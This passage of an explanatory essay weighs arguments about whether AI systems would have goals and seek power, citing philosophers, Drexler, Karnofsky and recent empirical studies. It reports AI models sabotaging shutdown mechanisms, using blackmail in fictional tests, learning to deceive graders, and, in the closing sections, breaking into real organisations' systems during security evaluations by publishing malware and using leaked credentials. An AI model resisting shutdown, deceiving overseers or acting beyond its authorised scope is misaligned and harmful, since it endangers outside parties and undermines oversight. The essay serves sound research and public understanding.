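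Miles's argument relies heavily on his definition of intelligence, because that definition leaves goals out. He says viewers can use the word differently if they like, but "you're still dead" if the stamp collector outwits them.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon see a deeper problem, which is that the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say it has two premises, that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which includes being better than humans at ethics, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. In their example, defenders of the argument readily suppose that a superintelligent Go player could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". Müller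 and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that killing all humans is bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could certainly consider the thought that something is bad. But he argues that if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false when the number of wins stays the same, and intelligence includes rejecting false claims. He accepts that the matter is less settled if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals.

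The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, maximising paperclips had never really been its goal. Miles says much the same about terminal goals in general. This makes the claim true by definition, so it isn't evidence about whether real AI systems will have such fixed terminal goals. It also doesn't address the Human Progress essay's complaint that the imagined agent has the fixed goals of an evolved creature.

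### Does knowledge improve values?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". Education has made people better at getting what they want, but he thinks it has also improved what they want and helped to end slavery. He notes that the paperclip maximiser would have mastered moral philosophy, if only to deceive us, yet would never use it to question its own goal. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it's trivial.

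He also regards the Second World War as a test of the thesis, because most of the best scientists found Nazism contemptible. The argument from education is better than this one, which is weak because the Nazis' racial laws had driven many of those scientists out of their jobs.

*the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay that quotes Aaronson, goes further. Its author is fairly confident that there are objective moral truths, and expects a superintelligence to discover them and act on them. The essay borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about suffering that will fall on a future Tuesday. The author argues that a fully rational person would drop this indifference, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. Bostrom had already used the same example to argue the opposite. He said the man may be irrational but could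 still be superb at planning, which is the ability that makes an AI dangerous. The essay's author still gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true, and puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%.

A commenter on the essay gives a good short reply to Aaronson. A child who learns that stealing hurts people may stop stealing, because the child already cares about not hurting people, but the same lesson wouldn't change a psychopath. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* develops this into the best answer to the objection, arguing that being excellent at moral reasoning doesn't give an agent any motive to act on its conclusions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Dung replies that if they are right, an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone wasn't judging sincerely,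 which "is not comforting".

Dung's reply counters the claim that intelligence *guarantees* good values. Aaronson's more modest claim can still hold if AI systems, like the child, start out with some human concerns. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models do. No agent can examine every option. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary, for example, could take 10^2000 forms. An agent so needs a sense of what is relevant, which depends on values, and language models absorb values from human text along with their knowledge. Heylighen therefore assigns zero probability to a language model suggesting that human flesh be fed into a paperclip factory.

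An estimate of zero is too low. Heylighen thinks the training texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and court reports are full of them. Successful fraudsters also have a sense of relevance, so having one doesn't guarantee kindness. Still, Heylighen gives a specific reason to expect human-like values, which is what Miles asked for.

Tests of language models give mixed support. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models' moral judgements were closer to people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short moral scenarios and found that the judgements of each company's larger, more capable models were further from those of a sample of Americans. *MoReBench* (2025) compared 14 models and found no significant link between how well they reasoned about morality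 and which values they prioritized, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Like GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad, these results are weak evidence of how a model would act.

The later stages of a language model's training use reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours over others. Dung notes that this method can make a system very good at almost anything the reward favours. Some video-game agents, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. He leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, there would be limits on the goals a system that capable could have, but those limits might not favour us. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition between AI agents would favour those that value expanding their own intelligence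 and keeping their options open, and that this would guarantee neither a goal like making paperclips nor human morality.

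## Whether AI systems want anything at all

A sceptic can accept that power is useful to agents but deny that AI systems are agents of the relevant kind. On this view, machines have no drives at all, which is a stronger claim than Pinker and LeCun's that machines lack a particular human drive. If that is true, the explainers' argument fails at its first step, which assumes that the AI has a terminal goal.

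### Goals without feelings

AISafety.info addresses this in a few sentences in *Is there a danger in anthropomorphizing AIs?*, which calls words like "wants" and "believes" "almost unavoidable" because our language grew out of experience with humans. It warns that these words can mislead us, and that intuitions about people are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do. It allows one exception, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, which might at least start out fairly human.

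That is sensible, but it doesn't tell readers when the word "wants" is justified. The Future of Life Institute's test is whether a goal is the simplest explanation of a machine's behaviour. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this narrow sense, and someone it was chasing wouldn't be comforted to hear that machines can't have goals. The example shows that goals don't require consciousness. It doesn't explain power-seeking, because a missile only steers towards heat and doesn't look for more fuel or interfere with the people who launched it.

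In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky prefers the word "aim", which he thinks sounds less human than "goal". By his definition, an AI aims at an outcome if it makes calculations, choices and plans to reach it, as the chess computer Deep Blue did with checkmate. He then imagines an AI assistant that has a web browser and is asked to buy a great TV for a great price. It could email sellers, deceive them or exploit security holes if that would help it get the TV.

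*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can also be biased in the opposite direction, by assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. It calls this "mechanomorphism". In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it beat him in a match. Kasparov had expected a machine to play like a human with something missing, but Deep Blue found moves like that sacrifice by searching through huge numbers of positions, with no passion for chess.

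The site also applies its rule to arguments on its own side. It rejects the story that AIs would resent working without pay. It also rejects the story that an AI would carry on blindly like a runaway lawnmower, since a capable system would know what its operators meant. But Deep Blue shows only that competence doesn't require feelings. Its programmers gave it its aim, so it isn't evidence of what aims training would produce in a more general system.

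### Where the goals would come from

Karnofsky answers that training by trial and error can teach an AI aims nobody intended. Suppose a judge marks an AI's answers to 100 questions and is wrong about five of them. An AI that always answers honestly scores 95, while one that always gives the answer the judge will believe scores 100. Training that favours high scores therefore favours the second habit, although nobody meant to teach deception. Bringing in a panel of auditors doesn't solve this, because the AI can learn to please the panel.

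He compares this with natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for reproducing but produced people who want status and pleasure and who use birth control. Developers who reward useful work might likewise get a system that aims at something merely correlated with useful work.

The marking example is convincing about deception, but a habit of pleasing judges isn't the same as wanting to control anything. Karnofsky assumes that companies will push their systems towards ever more open-ended tasks without taking specific countermeasures. Even on that assumption, he finds the step from unintended aims to defeating humanity less convincing than the rest of his case.

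A forum post, *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, makes the bolder claim in its title. It argues that an AI that wanted paperclips would perform well in training, because otherwise its developers would change it and it would never get its paperclips. The same is true of an AI with almost any other long-term goal, so rewarding good performance doesn't favor one of these goals over another. But this reasoning starts with a system that is already very capable and has a long-term goal. What the system learned earlier could determine that goal, so the goal wouldn't have to be random.

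### Drexler's alternative

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that the rational agent began as "an idealized model of human decision makers". According to *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, Drexler objects that the model discards the contents of human minds but keeps those minds' role in guiding decisions. Someone who imagines an AI without hormones or ambition may therefore still be imagining a person.

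The best reply is that a model's origin doesn't limit its use. Probability theory grew out of games of chance, but it also works well for insurance. The model fits any AI that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects.

Drexler argues that very capable systems need not fit the model, a point that is harder to answer. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), he accepts that arguments from instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions", but one condition is that the system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. He thinks people forget this because they generalise from evolved animals. Training selects settings for how well they do on tasks, not for the survival of any particular system.

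He therefore expects "responsive agency", in which an AI applies its abilities when someone gives it a job. For a large project, some AI systems would propose plans, others would assess them, and people would choose among them. Further systems would then carry out the tasks with limited authority and resources. Smarter components would improve the arrangement without needing lasting goals of their own.

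Drexler argues that his opponents must show that *all* sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs don't. This is too generous to his own side, because the explainers can agree that safe designs exist and still worry about the ones companies will actually build. Someone who wants an AI to run a business unsupervised won't choose a panel of advisers instead. Drexler's proposal could matter a great deal if developers adopted it, but they may not adopt it just because it's possible.

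The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a co-author of *The Selfish Machine*, draws on Drexler's essay. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says the whole debate confuses two meanings of "goal". He contrasts evolved drives with narrow targets, as the Human Progress essay does, and adds that a digital system has no self to serve. In his view, a language model shows only "the appearance of deception" because it gains nothing by misleading anyone. That is a reasonable way for a biologist to use the word, but a chatbot that misleads someone can still cost them money even if it gains nothing.

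His distinction is more useful for making predictions. An AI with drives of its own should pursue the same goals across unrelated tasks, while one with only narrow targets should stop when the task is finished. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", defends talk of AI motivations as "useful and predictive" in a reply that Boudry quotes. Predictions like these two could test that claim.

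### Does the argument need human examples?

The explainers rely largely on examples about people. Miles describes strangers who want money and parents who refuse a pill, AISafety.info uses a charitable donor, and Karnofsky describes employees who learn to look useful to the boss. These examples are easy to follow, but the people in them have lasting identities and concerns. Drexler and Boudry dispute whether AI systems have anything similar.

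The argument that power is useful for almost any goal doesn't depend on human examples. A route planner for electric cars adds charging stops to almost any long journey, wherever the driver is going, and nobody thinks it wants electricity. The example also shows the argument's limits, because the planner never tries to take over the charging station. Human examples matter more to the claim that training will produce broad, lasting goals. Karnofsky offers his comparison with evolution as evidence for that claim, and humans are his only precedent.

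*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) identifies another human assumption in the word "power". The usual argument assumes that an AI's world model (its internal picture of how the world works) resembles ours. Without that assumption, it isn't clear that the AI would pursue money, influence or any other kind of power we would recognise.

This objection is strongest against systems that learn from something other than human records. A language model learns to predict text about banks, passwords and governments, and according to AISafety.info, such models seem likely to "pick up human concepts". Any system that has to get things done in a human economy will also do badly if it can't work out what money is for. An AI with a stranger world model wouldn't necessarily be safer. The paper warns that it might discover kinds of power that nobody anticipated.

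### Human motives in the training text

If language models absorb human values from text, as Heylighen argues, they may also absorb less welcome motives, such as the wish to stay alive, get rich and beat rivals. This possibility makes Pinker's claim that machines lack our drives less secure than when he made it in 2015, and it weakens the explainers' claim that an AI's mind would be alien. Drexler calls this way of acquiring motives the "mimicry channel" and thinks the patterns learned through it depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives.

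*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI has this kind of influence. It compared four small language models that differed only in the AI-related text they learned from. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high.

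The researchers then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas and asked it to choose, as an AI assistant, between a good action and a bad one. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown, would help with many different goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
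|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 51% doesn't suggest a strong tendency towards bad behaviour. The extra bad stories also made no difference on the textbook questions. The good stories had a large effect on both sets of questions, and it lasted through further training. After the models had the same training as assistants, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories made 9% bad choices, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one at that stage.

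These results support Drexler's view that learned patterns are easy to change, and they only modestly support the fear that gloomy writing about AI will make AI dangerous. (AISafety.info's team helped provide the study's collection of safety writing.) But the models were tested on two-option questions, not long tasks. They were also trained without the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, which Karnofsky expects to produce unintended aims.

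### Shutdown tests

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the evidence provides some support for concerns about power-seeking but is "far from definitive". One piece of this evidence comes from Palisade Research, which gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

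For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, 1,000 times for each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. It did so in:

- 7% of runs when the instructions didn't mention a shutdown
- 84% when they told it to allow one
- 100% when they said that allowing it took priority over everything else
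- 100% when they added that a newer model would replace it

In the first version, 93% of runs didn't count as compliance, but not all of these were sabotage, because a model also failed the test if it tried to save its answers first. When Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions, not an innate "survival drive", caused the resistance, although Palisade's own clearer instructions had not removed it entirely.

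This is good evidence against a survival drive in these models, but the explainers never said that an AI would need one. Gemini's reasoning, like that of Russell's coffee robot, was about finishing its task. A commenter on the post made this point, and one of the researchers replied that the results fit a "narrow" kind of instrumental convergence, tied to the task at hand, and needn't involve a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that the theory requires only the narrow kind, because a more capable AI would notice that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

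The commenter is right about the theory, but a clear instruction outweighed that reasoning in every run. Carlsmith's qualification, "other things equal", matters because other things were not equal in this test.

### Blackmail and break-ins

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which AI models, acting as agents in a fictional company, used blackmail. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) disputes the usual reading of the results. Drawing on Nietzsche's critique of language, Costa argues that researchers assume an agent behind the model's words, and that this assumption affects how they design and interpret tests. According to Costa, the main danger is incoherent systems combined with people who project minds onto them, especially in armies and companies.

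The warning is fair, particularly for tests that resemble short stories, since a model that is good at continuing stories may supply the expected plot. But an incoherent system with access to email can still send a threat. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing a system's specific capacities, which is more productive than arguing over whether it is really an agent. We can ask whether a system keeps working towards an outcome when something blocks it, and whether it stops when there is evidence that it should.

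Some recent incidents help answer those questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

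Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the cases in July. At that stage the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling its surroundings a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, which is a mistake anyone can make with a system that talks. Further tests on Mythos 5 gave a less comfortable picture:

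- Shown the evidence from the run one piece at a time, separate copies of the model judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.
- At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way.
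- An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped that line of attack completely.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of this, because the original prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Ambiguity doesn't explain why a clear reminder became so much less effective within three turns. That looks more like a text predictor continuing the pattern of its earlier actions, which is closer to imitation than to weighing outcomes.

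Neither explanation accounts well for the model's persistence. Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand steps trying to get its software published. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number, though nobody had given it the goal of getting money. This is the kind of instrumental reasoning the explainers describe.

It wasn't a bid for lasting power, though. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other AIs and no attempt to hide what had happened. Those findings fit Boudry's picture of an AI pursuing narrow targets better than one of an AI with its own ambitions, but they also show how much harm a narrow target can cause. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has given METR, which evaluates AI systems, access to investigate independently.

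Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a separate case where the internet access was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 this access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic also simulated the first Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.
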